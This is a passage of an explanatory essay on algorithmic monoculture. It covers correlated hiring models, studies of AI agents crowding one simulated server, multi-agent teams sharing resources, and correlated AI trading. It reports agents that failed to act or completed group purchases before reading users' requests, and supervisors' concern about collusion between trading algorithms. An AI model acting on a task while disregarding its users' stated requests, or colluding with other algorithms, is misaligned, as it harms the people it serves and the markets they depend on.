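Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Independent algorithms can collectively find good candidates that one algorithm would miss, and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates and learn how they perform. In Peng and Garg's model, as the number of equally accurate, independent algorithms grows, firms become almost certain to hire only the best people. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that firms could instead share one ensemble of all their algorithms, which could do at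 least as well. They are unsure whether this is practical. The ensemble would also remove only the errors that the algorithms don't share.

How often people are excluded in practice depends on how much models disagree. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested two opposite concerns: that models agree so much that the same people always lose, and that equally accurate models disagree so much that the result depends on which one a decision-maker happens to use. They ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but few people had every model decide against them. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model.

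The apparent conflict with the 20% in the hiring simulation may come partly from study design. Every additional model is another chance to succeed, and each firm in Kim and colleagues' study could accept only a quarter of applicants, however many were qualified. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* concludes that the most realistic outcome lies between the two extremes.

### Agents that compete for the same resource

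Similar decisions can cause harm even when each is sensible. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents each had one job to complete before a deadline and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In the central test, A had been down, and the official status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left, and the researchers gave them all a record showing that A had just completed a job.

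If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The best result is therefore eight, for example with seven agents at A and two at B. When the instructions explained how A could recover, every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent in all 24 groups chose A, so each group completed six jobs and left B unused. Each agent was right that A was working, but with eight others there, it had a two-in-three chance of success at A and would have been certain to succeed at B. All five models in the study left some capacity unused.

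Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. In some groups all the agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread their requests over both servers, and more jobs got done. Each server's overall share of the choices barely changed, so the improvement came from making the agents' choices less correlated. This is stronger evidence than the hiring data because the researchers changed the correlation directly and left almost everything else the same.

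Variety does not help when agents need to coordinate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. The researchers tested 77 scenarios with up to five models. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 5:

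| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patient details spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

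In the group orders and bookings, the single agent followed one user's explicit request about twice as often as the teams did. Having one model decide for everyone is the extreme case of monoculture, but the single agent did better because it had every user's preferences and could set priorities.

The teams failed because agents did not act or acted before reading their messages, rather than because they shared mistakes. When the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams with a common employer. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading a request that would have changed it. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages,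 73% of them respected the request, compared with 46% without the block.

Each team ran on a single model, so the study can't show whether different models would have coordinated better or worse. It does suggest that a shared plan can matter more than independent judgement. The agents in the server experiment also needed a way to divide themselves between A and B, and random variety was only a rough substitute for a plan.

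### Correlated trading

Financial markets have the same crowding problem as the servers, because a price moves further when more traders buy or sell at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of "the potential for AI-based participants to take increasingly correlated positions" (quoted in the blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, elmerdata 2026). The committee said this could happen if many traders used the same few models or datasets, or if their separately built models became very similar.

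The variance formula for averages shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 traders each mistakenly buy or sell one unit, with equal probability. If their mistakes are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about 10 units. If the correlation between any two traders is 0.25, the imbalance is about 51 units. If they all make the same mistake, it is 100. A modest correlation thus produces about half the imbalance of complete monoculture, even though any two traders would still often disagree.

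The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, raised the issue again in its annual report of June 2026. According to elmerdata, it called for supervisors to get a better view of model-driven correlated positions, herding, and possible collusion between algorithms. Both institutions warned of a risk but did not report a measured effect. To measure it, a supervisor would need to compare positions across firms, because one firm's records don't show how many others are about to make the same trade.
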